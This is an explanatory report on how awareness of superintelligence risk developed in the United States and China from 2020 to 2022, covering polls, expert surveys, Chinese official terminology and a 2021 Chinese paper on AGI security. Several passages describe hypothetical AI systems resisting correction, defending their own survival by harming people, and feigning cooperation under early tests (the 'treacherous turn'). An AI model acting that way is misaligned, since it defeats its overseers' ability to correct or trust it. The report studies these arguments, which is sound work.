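# Awareness of Superintelligence Risk in the United States and China, 2020 to 2024

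## What awareness of superintelligence risk means and how it is measured

Superintelligence risk is the possibility that people will build an AI system far more capable than themselves and lose control of it, causing a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Before 2020, the idea circulated mostly among researchers and a few famous technologists. By the end of 2024, American pollsters were asking the public about it and legislators had debated it. The Chinese Communist Party had also called for a system to oversee AI safety, but its wording did not make clear which dangers its leaders meant.

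Superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any harm on a very large scale. For example, an AI-assisted epidemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

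People who fear superintelligence reason roughly as follows. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot reliably tell from the finished system what it will aim at in circumstances the training did not cover. It could end up with an aim its makers did not intend, and almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has more money and computing power, and avoids correction. If a weak system pursued these advantages, engineers could find and repair the fault, but a system better than people at planning, persuasion and programming might be able to stop them.

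Specialists disagree about nearly every step. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning).

### The idea before 2020

Versions of the argument go back to the 1960s, but *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought it to a wide readership. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, and that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and gathering resources. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many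 AI researchers signed it. The letter did not mention extinction, though the attached research agenda discussed controlling superintelligent systems. The institute's second letter, that July, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control, which is a separate concern because a weapon can be dangerous without being especially intelligent.

In China, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published an article in 2015 on the possibility of a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them. His reasons included machines' ability to run without rest, cooperate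 at any scale and repeatedly improve themselves. He was mostly hopeful, and thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people and might let them overcome their physical limits. But he said it remained to be seen whether humanity would meet "angels or devils".

### Five meanings of awareness

Huang had plainly considered the claim in 2015 and took its premise seriously, but he was not very worried. Anyone counting "aware" scientists would have to decide whether he qualified. The same problem arises with the public, because "awareness" can mean at least five things: having heard the claim, thinking it likely, worrying about it, ranking it above other risks, and supporting action against it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the polling literature, similarly separates what people think about something, how they feel about it and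 what they do.

Pollsters tend to ask what people have heard about AI in general, not whether they have heard that it might kill everyone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults, found that only 5% had heard nothing about AI by the summer of 2026. Such self-reports are also imprecise. When the centre asked mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, the correlation between their two answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

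How likely people think extinction from AI is depends heavily on the period they are asked about. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, which covers polls from 2023, reports that 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely in the next ten years and 22% in the next fifty. Such answers may not reflect beliefs at all. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works to raise awareness of existential risks, also asked for probabilities. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that many respondents gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they did not see AI as an extinction risk.

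People's worry about extinction is related to how likely they think it is, but can't be inferred from it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably be very concerned, given the stakes, and someone who thinks extinction likely may feel little worry. Asking people to rank AI against other issues distinguishes them further. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Politicians respond more to which issues voters prioritize than to how likely voters think extinction is, so Congress can face little pressure even when many voters think it likely.

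More people may support action on AI than worry about its risks, because people favour rules on AI for many reasons, including jobs and privacy. Respondents can also express support without having to act on it. Dreksler and colleagues warn against assuming that an attitude in a survey will affect how someone behaves politically. With surveys by campaign groups, it is especially important to check which question produced each headline. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", but the question's premise was that companies would develop it without proper safeguards. A respondent who expects good safeguards could therefore agree without expecting harm.

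### How the wording of a question changes the figure

In April 2023 two organisations surveyed Americans about AI and human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory measured unprompted awareness, the share of people who name AI without seeing it as an option. It asked people to list three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", and counted 12% as aware because they wrote AI or something close to it, including "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". The polling company YouGov measured prompted concern, the share who say they are worried when asked about the risk directly. It asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said they were concerned.

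| What the question measured | Pollster | Americans in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking AI as the most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |
| Naming AI, unprompted, among three possible causes | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% |
| Thinking AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity | YouGov | 44% |
| Being at least somewhat concerned that it will | YouGov | 46% |
| Supporting a six-month pause on some AI development | YouGov | 57% to 61%, depending on wording |

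The 12% and the 46% come from samples recruited in different ways, so comparing them is not a clean experiment. The Observatory recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, while YouGov weighted a sample of 1,000 from its own panel to resemble adult citizens. But chance variation in a sample of 300 is about four points either way, too little to explain the 34-point gap.

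YouGov's poll contains better evidence that naming a danger creates some of the concern. The pollsters first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. When the pollsters then named particular causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. This is inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending. A quarter of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion, which gives some idea of how many people will report concern about any threat a poll names.

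Naming the risk is only part of the explanation, though. When YouGov (2025) showed people a list of eleven causes of extinction and let them choose up to three, 16% chose robots or AI and 2% chose aliens. Although the list named AI, the 16% figure was far closer to the result of the open question than to that of the concern question. Whether respondents have to choose between AI and other dangers seems to matter most, since they can be concerned about all of them but could select only three from the list.

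Whether opinion appears to have changed also depends on the question asked. When YouGov (2026) repeated its question three years later, prompted concern was almost unchanged at 45%. Unprompted awareness rose over a similar period, to 34% in the Observatory's latest round in 2026. The number of people who say they are worried may have stayed the same while the idea came to mind more readily, though the Observatory calls its method rough.

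### What each kind of evidence can show

Only public polls include people who have never thought about the matter, so only they can show how widespread a view is. Apart from question wording, their main weakness is who answers. Among 112 AI surveys whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Another 43% recruited people online with no attempt to make the sample representative. Annenberg's panel is a probability sample, while YouGov draws on volunteers and corrects by weighting. Dreksler and colleagues also knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI as of January 2025, so any account of a trend relies on the few questions that happened to be repeated.

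Surveys of AI researchers reach people who know the technology, but their results also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half answered 5% or more. One researcher who had declined to take part objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that framing the question this way promotes the idea. A year later O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 3% named existential risk and another 4% gave answers about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

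O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. It shows that few researchers put that risk first, but many could still believe in it. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud, which is already happening. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. Reading the research may make experts more concerned, or experts who are already concerned may be more likely to read it.

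Most researchers do not reply to such surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who began the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives that 4% as their response rate, and 15% as the rate for AI Impacts' own survey. At either rate, people with strong views could have been more likely to reply. Both surveys also provide little information about China. Of the respondents who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, only 8%, about 300 people, named China, and all of them had published in English and answered an English questionnaire.

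For China, most of the evidence consists of what prominent people have said and what official bodies have published. This evidence shows elite attention, meaning how much and in what terms senior scientists, advisers and officials discuss a subject. Speeches, papers and open letters can be tied to named people and dates. They include the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), unofficial meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. Such statements record the views of the people who signed them, but they don't show how common those views are, because colleagues who disagreed or had no opinion aren't counted.

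Chinese statements raise the further question of whether the speakers are sincere. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* acknowledges that experts there seldom contradict Party guidelines in public and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a line, and what they choose to discuss is some indication of what they think. The essay also gives good reason to doubt that the statements are meant to impress foreigners, because most of those it cites are in Chinese, and many come from events with entirely Chinese audiences. Vanity is more likely to distort what scientists say, since talking about distant dangers can make them look far-sighted. It helps to compare their statements with their work. Huang has called for putting as much into dealing with the risks as into development, but the Beijing academy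 has not produced much safety research.

Official documents show what an institution was willing to commit to, but they are poor evidence of what its members believe. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in November 2023. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) points out that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. Those officials therefore had reason to sign whether or not they shared the concern about frontier AI.

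This makes the two countries hard to compare. A speech by an eminent scientist in Beijing is best compared with one by an eminent scientist in California, since comparing it with a poll of American adults tells us very little.

### Reading Chinese official language

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers usually use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm and "security" for enemies and threats to the state. Chinese writers can rely on context to show which meaning they intend, but official texts often provide little context.

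For years, senior Party leaders have spoken of ensuring that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). *Anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure", so the phrase has two possible readings. One is that China's AI should be secure against foreign interference and under China's own control. The other, which readers familiar with the superintelligence debate will see, is that AI systems should behave as intended and remain under human control. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judges from the context that leaders mainly had national security and sovereign control in mind. He translates ambiguous uses of *anquan* as "safety/security", which is clumsy but prevents mistakes. For instance, China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens'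 economic and social rights. An English summary could truthfully call these safety tests but mislead readers about their purpose.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, causes similar confusion because it can also mean general-purpose AI. An official plan to promote it may refer to a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or just to a chatbot with many uses.

Who is speaking matters as much as the vocabulary. Sheehan argues that technology executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States. Chinese executives have less appetite for shaping public debate and less ability to do so, and the government tends to fill its advisory bodies with academics and consult them as it develops policy. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy,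 chaired the expert committee that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which included a call to keep AI always under human control. People in such positions can get a warning into government documents, which Chinese company founders usually cannot. Their warnings compete there with advice about economic growth and catching up with the United States, often from the same scientists.

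## The United States from 2020 to the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The best evidence of what Americans thought about superintelligence risk before that comes from a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, according to the center's *Executive summary* of the results. Zhang and Dafoe published the findings in January 2019 and called them "more suggestive than conclusive".

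### What Americans expected in 2018

The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" and did not mention superintelligence. The term meant machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person, which is close to AGI. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

AI researchers had been far more cautious in 2016, when they put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50% by 2061. Wording could explain part of the gap, because the researchers' question required machines to beat all humans, not just the median human. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on these forecasts, discounts this explanation, saying that a pilot survey with the researchers' definition also produced early dates. But the definition it prints for the pilot describes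 a computer with the intelligence of an average person. That is no stricter than the main survey's definition, so the pilot doesn't show whether wording contributed to the gap.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked people how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be if someone could build such machines. More than four years before ChatGPT's release, 12% chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% chose "on balance bad", about a quarter expected a good outcome, and 18% did not know. The idea of extinction came from the survey's wording, and some people who chose "extremely bad" may have had a lesser disaster in mind.

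Men and people with programming experience were more supportive than others of building advanced AI. Support was 39% among men and 25% among women, which is some evidence against the claim that mainly men fear advanced AI.

At the start of the questionnaire, Zhang and Dafoe had also asked about 15 global risks, which they defined as things that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent rated five of the risks on how likely they were within ten years and how severe they would be, with 2 meaning moderate and 3 severe. The averages below, for seven of the risks, come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

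| Risk | Mean likelihood within ten years | Mean impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 disasters, and only climate change scored lower for impact. The ranking is more informative than the percentages. If the averages were accurate, about eight of the 15 disasters would be expected within a decade, and Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people tended to choose the middle answer, 40% to 60%.

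The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* offers two explanations for why Americans rated AI so low as a global risk when 12% thought it might end in extinction. They may not have seen AI as a serious risk, or they may have feared it but expected the harm to come after the ten years the survey asked about. The second explanation is possible but a little strained, since the median respondent thought advanced AI was more likely than not by 2028. The first is probably right for most people, because the average could be low even with 12% frightened if nearly everyone else was unconcerned.

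Respondents also rated the importance of 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. They rated data privacy highest and "critical AI systems failure" lowest, although the scores were close and they considered all 13 important.

### Polls from 2020 to 2022

Very few pollsters followed this up. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list last updated in January 2024, contains 45 surveys, only four of which date from between January 2020 and the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts records no question about extinction in any of the four. This is odd, because an earlier poll on the subject had produced striking results. In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult found that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe's ranking a year later suggests that few of those who agreed would have put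 AI first if they had been shown other threats.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports a YouGov survey of 2,700 adults conducted in February and March 2020. Of the ten possible effects of AI it listed, the closest to a long-run danger was that AI would "change what it means to be human". This was considered likely, very likely or certain by 39% of respondents, compared with about 65% for AI displacing workers. While 69% agreed that AI would have unintended consequences, these could range from a biased hiring tool to a global catastrophe.

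Calice and colleagues included a more useful true-or-false question in the same survey, about whether AI programmers know exactly how their algorithms adapt to new information. Programmers do not know this, and the argument for superintelligence risk depends partly on that fact. Of the respondents, 39% answered correctly, 36% thought that programmers do know, and 25% had no idea. Two-thirds said they never or rarely came across stories about AI while using social media for something else. Most Americans in early 2020 were therefore poorly placed to consider the argument, let alone reject it.

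The poll that most closely addressed loss of control was Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 2,200 adults in September 2021. 52% thought it likely that AI would become smarter than humans, and 51% thought it likely that humans would be unable to control it. Of 18 possible consequences of wider AI use, AI becoming uncontrollable ranked eighth, with 67% concerned, behind others such as loss of privacy (74%) and fewer jobs (71%).

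Half the public appeared to accept two of the main premises of the argument more than a year before ChatGPT, but only 29% said that the negatives of wider AI use outweighed the positives. So at least 22% of respondents expected people to be unable to control AI but did not say that it would do more harm than good. They may have been thinking of something much milder than a machine that resists its makers, such as a social media algorithm that nobody can control. The question did not mention a date or a consequence. The respondents' quick answers also deserve limited weight, because 38% called the use of AI to make deepfakes "responsible".

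The other two surveys on the list, by Pew in 2021 and by MITRE and Harris in 2022, covered general concern and malicious use.

### How the idea reached Washington

Philosophers, donors and AI companies took the risk much more seriously than the public did. In March 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI that does not share human values at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war. Ord acknowledged that these were personal judgements rather than the output of a model. But he ranked AI as the greatest risk, whereas the American public had ranked it near the bottom, and his estimates gave advocates numbers to quote. The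 book was especially influential among donors and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Some founders of AI companies held similar views. In 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of a race to AGI that would leave too little time for safety precautions. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.

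At least a few people in government knew the argument that superintelligence could be dangerous well, but it had little visible effect on policy. In a 2016 report on AI, the White House under President Obama discussed superintelligence and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, provided most of the money for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that opened in Washington in 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at Ord's institute. He later sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and, in 2021, became an adviser to President Biden on technology and national security.

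### Competition with China

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI, and the commission's final report, published in March 2021, was the most ambitious official American study of the subject in these years. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission. Its central demand was that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies become "AI-ready" by 2025 (Defense One, *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, 2021). The Washington Times (2021) quotes its reason: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work complained that Americans had not grappled with how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare.

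A draft that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) circulated in January warned that China was recruiting talent and acquiring technology, that American chip supplies depended on vulnerable factories in Asia, and that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and repression. The draft held that states would differ more in how they used AI than in how good their AI was. This view treats the purposes of whoever has the technology as the main danger and assumes that they will be able to control it.

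The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence does mention general AI. Its introductory chapter on the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, lists it among five frontiers of research for the coming decade, which also include edge computing and teamwork between people and machines. The chapter stresses that existing systems had narrow abilities, fundamentally unlike human ones, but acknowledges that few people had foreseen the recent progress in language. It also lists several weaknesses of machine learning, including that models are opaque and can fail when circumstances differ from their training. People who fear superintelligence start from much the same facts, but the commission was mainly interested in whether the government could rely on the systems it was about to buy. The commission also recommended that the United States publicly affirm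 that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

Other policymakers focused on more immediate harms. Andrew Yang campaigned for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on automation's threat to jobs. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and faulty automated decisions. That same month the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, largely because of their military uses.

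Anyone who expects humans to lose control of advanced AI has reason to dislike this emphasis, since a government racing a rival has less time for caution. But there is little evidence that voters would have rewarded a different emphasis. In its 2018 survey, the Center for the Governance of AI tested several messages before asking about military AI and cooperation with China. A message about the dangers of an arms race slightly reduced support for military investment, but one about AI's threat to humanity had no detectable effect on answers to either question.

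### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress came closest to addressing superintelligence risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a law about disasters that Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced in June 2022. Congress passed a version of it as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 23 December, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but the June text already contained the important wording on technology.

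The definitions, now in the U.S. Code, do not name AI. Their examples of global catastrophic and existential threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and, last, "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". An AI system that escaped its developers' control would fit this last example, which covers accidents and threats that arise during development.

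But the senators may not have had that case in mind. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the report that accompanied the bill, names AI as a technology that might pose a catastrophic risk by "being abused", meaning misused by people. The bill Portman and Peters first introduced in Congress listed human extinction among the possible consequences of the threats it covered. The final definition refers instead to the collapse of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilization, although the law separately defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

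The law requires very little. The Senate bill would have set up a committee of senior officials from across the government, but the final version requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment. They must report to Congress within a year and then once every ten years, a long interval for a technology that changes as fast as AI. A later section of the U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to consult experts on each kind of threat. AI companies have no duties under the law. The RAND Corporation published the first assessment in October 2024. It treated AI as one of six hazards, so the officials responsible had by then interpreted "emerging technologies" to include AI.

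## China from 2020 to the release of ChatGPT

The few people in China who publicly discussed superintelligence risk before ChatGPT were mostly senior academics, several of whom also advised the government. In the United States, philosophers, donors and company founders brought the risk to Washington's attention. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), which reproduces the summary of a survey of the field by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia, treats the Chinese experts who voiced worries about advanced AI in 2016 as exceptions. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, but neither of China's two main AI conferences held a dedicated session on it before 2023. Concordia organises discussions of AI safety in China, so it had no obvious reason to understate the early interest.

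At one of those conferences, the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2020, speakers discussed laws, ethical rules and technical standards. According to Chen (2020), the American computer scientist John Hopcroft expected hackers to fight future wars and wanted engineers to build AI systems that could withstand attacks and faults. Chen also explained that even a neural network's developers may not fully understand how it reaches a decision. But the examples in Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, had little to do with superintelligence. One was a system that mistook an upside-down fire engine for a sledge. Chen found discrimination more frightening and described a London medical school's admissions program that deducted 15 points from applicants without European names.

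A month later Wang Yanyu, a historian of technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published an article that did look further ahead, *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"; Wang, 2020). He separated the harms AI was already causing from a major future risk, "strong AI", another Chinese term for AGI. He thought existing oversight would largely fail to contain the growing risks, because ethical constraints would stop working, companies would not regulate themselves, terrorists could use the technology and researchers recognised no forbidden areas. He wanted scholars to create a specialised field to study these risks. He described the field in his subtitle as urgently in need of opening up, which suggests that few people were working in it. Wang was not eminent, so his article is some evidence that the idea had spread beyond a few famous scientists.

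### The first prominent warnings

Fang Binxing, who directs a national engineering laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University, gave one of the starkest early warnings. He is best known for helping design the Great Firewall, the system that censors China's internet, and officials had relied on his technical advice for years. In a 2020 text on AI safety and security, he considered what would happen if AI systems that can act in the world came to defend a "right to survive" and were willing to harm people to protect themselves. He concluded that they would be able to fight people, with disastrous results for humanity.

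Fang's conclusion is close to Bostrom's, but Bostrom had explained why a system would try to preserve itself. In this passage, Fang assumed that the systems had already evolved a need to defend themselves.

The translation comes from *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), which collects statements from both countries. Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese terms such as "AGI", "existential risk" and "alignment", and chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They did not try to be systematic or to describe the debate about whether such risks are plausible, so their collection can't show how many of Fang's colleagues agreed with him. Of the 12 Chinese statements they quote, only three date from 2020 to 2022, and one of those is a general call for international cooperation on ethics.

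Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had a higher standing among scientists than Fang. Yao was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2004 he returned to China as a dean at Tsinghua, where he set up an undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, whose graduates have founded some of China's leading AI companies. His university also brings him closer to officials. Tsinghua has strong connections to government decision-makers, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

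It is harder to establish how worried Yao was in these years. Sheehan dates Yao's first public references to AI safety to about 2020 but doesn't quote them, and notes that he spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023. In December 2021 Yao addressed a forum at Tsinghua as chair of its Institute for AI International Governance. *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021) reports that he recommended research on algorithms, computing power and privacy protection, and said that balanced and inclusive governance would make AI more secure. These remarks are general enough that someone who had never thought about superintelligence could have made them. The report appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, which may have left out something more pointed. Yao later warned of extinction, but these sources don't show that he was already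 worried about it in 2020 or 2021.

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI and the ethics of AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had more direct access to officials. He belongs to the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which had seven experts in 2023, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*. He was also affiliated with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose 2019 principles for AI covered long-term planning as well as research and use.

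*Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), a set of slides for a talk that November, compared visions of where AI should go. They included the "friendly AI" of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that had worked on superintelligence for two decades, and the "beneficial AI" of the Future of Life Institute. Zeng was therefore familiar with the American groups most concerned about superintelligence. He proposed "harmonious AI", in which people and machines would live in symbiosis. He arranged approaches on a range from human-centred to centred on ecology or the cosmos, which addressed a broader question than how people can keep control of machines. His best-known warnings about extinction came after the release of ChatGPT.

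### The 2021 paper on AGI

The most detailed Chinese treatment of the subject from this period is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), a seven-page paper published in June 2021 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its co-authors included Huang Tiejun, who had written about a "superbrain" in 2015, and Gao Wen, the laboratory director who had briefed the Politburo on AI. The Chinese title uses the term "strong AI", so AGI here does not mean a chatbot with many uses. The paper's conception of AGI is unusual. It defines AGI as a set of systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, but also associates it with consciousness, values and even instincts, and refers to a "machine with a soul".

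Liu and colleagues identified three sources of risk:

- **Models that people cannot interpret.** If doctors do not know which factors a diagnostic system considered, they can judge its reliability only from statistics, and cannot confirm that nothing else has affected its objective.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket failed because its software produced a number too large for the hardware to store. In the same way, an AGI system could fail when its designers' assumptions stopped holding, or when hackers attacked it.
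- **Consciousness that people cannot control.** People might control the first version of an AGI system well, but it could then work out better ways to improve itself than they could, and go on to surpass human understanding by a long way.

The argument from an intelligence explosion develops the last of these. In this argument, people design the algorithms until computers can design intelligence themselves. Computers then take over the work, progress speeds up sharply, and nobody can permanently guarantee that the resulting algorithms are reliable. Once a system is conscious and better than people at everything, it may stop obeying them. The paper calls this the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for a system cooperating while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong. Early tests would not rule this out, because the system could adopt different strategies in different circumstances.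 The paper concludes that if an intelligence explosion happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and that people must find countermeasures in advance.

They proposed countermeasures for two stages. While AGI is still in research, scientists should learn to interpret models, write explicit rules that limit what a system may do, monitor its behaviour and interrupt it when it departs from human values. They should also standardise model design, training methods, data and safety guarantees. When AGI comes into use, developers should guard against misuse and design errors, choose a system's motivations in advance and give it human values. The paper also recommended international cooperation and training more specialists.

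They acknowledged how hard some of this would be. A rule against harming humans has to define both "harm" and "human". A system with the goal of making people smile could achieve it by stimulating their facial muscles.

Little of this was new. The paper's main methods of choosing a system's motivations came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Sheehan observes that researchers elsewhere had long debated similar claims. The paper is still useful evidence of awareness, because it shows that well-placed Chinese scientists had read the argument and were willing to endorse it in print. It doesn't show how much of the text Gao wrote. He is listed last of seven authors, as senior academics often are. But he later lectured on the subject, which is better evidence of his interest than the paper alone.

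In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren accepts that the three sources of risk roughly match categories that Western researchers had already used, but finds parts of the paper confused. For example, the paper recommends basing AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, and predicts that this would make models easier to interpret. Elmgren grants that one general mechanism might be easier to study than many specialised ones, but notes that it might also be more abstract and harder to understand, and that researchers were very far from understanding any significant mechanism in such models. The paper also seems to use "consciousness" both for a desirable property that helps a system learn efficiently and for a dangerous one that lets it escape control. It calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil human values, but then says that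 reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating a whole brain.

These criticisms are fair, and the paper's conclusion has a similar problem. It said AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which is hard to reconcile with a system that learns how to learn. A few lines later, it recommended that humanity design a "controlled intelligence explosion". However, the paper described the danger more clearly than the remedies, and the flaws in the remedies don't show that the danger was misunderstood.

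The 2021 paper also did not treat the danger as a reason to avoid building AGI. Chinese scientists had argued about this in 2018 in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, advised against active research on strong AI and said mainstream academics did not regard it as a direction for the field. Huang replied a month later that humanity could not settle for weak AI and that nothing could halt the evolution of intelligence. The paper mentions both views and in effect sides with Huang, treating AGI as something to prepare for.

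In the introduction, Liu and colleagues also wrote that Chinese academics and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to AGI security, and that China's research on AGI security lagged behind the international frontier. They had an interest in making their subject look neglected, but Concordia's survey reached much the same conclusion. It also found that Chinese laboratories had published ethical principles since 2018, but that these were fairly general and did not specifically address the safety of the most advanced models.

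### Human control in official documents

A few official texts had touched on the subject before 2021. In 2019 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published a white paper on the *anquan* of AI, translated by CSET as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). The white paper used this one word to cover risks to national security, ethics, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy. The committee also worried that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves, which is a premise of the intelligence explosion, but it treated this as one technical point among many.

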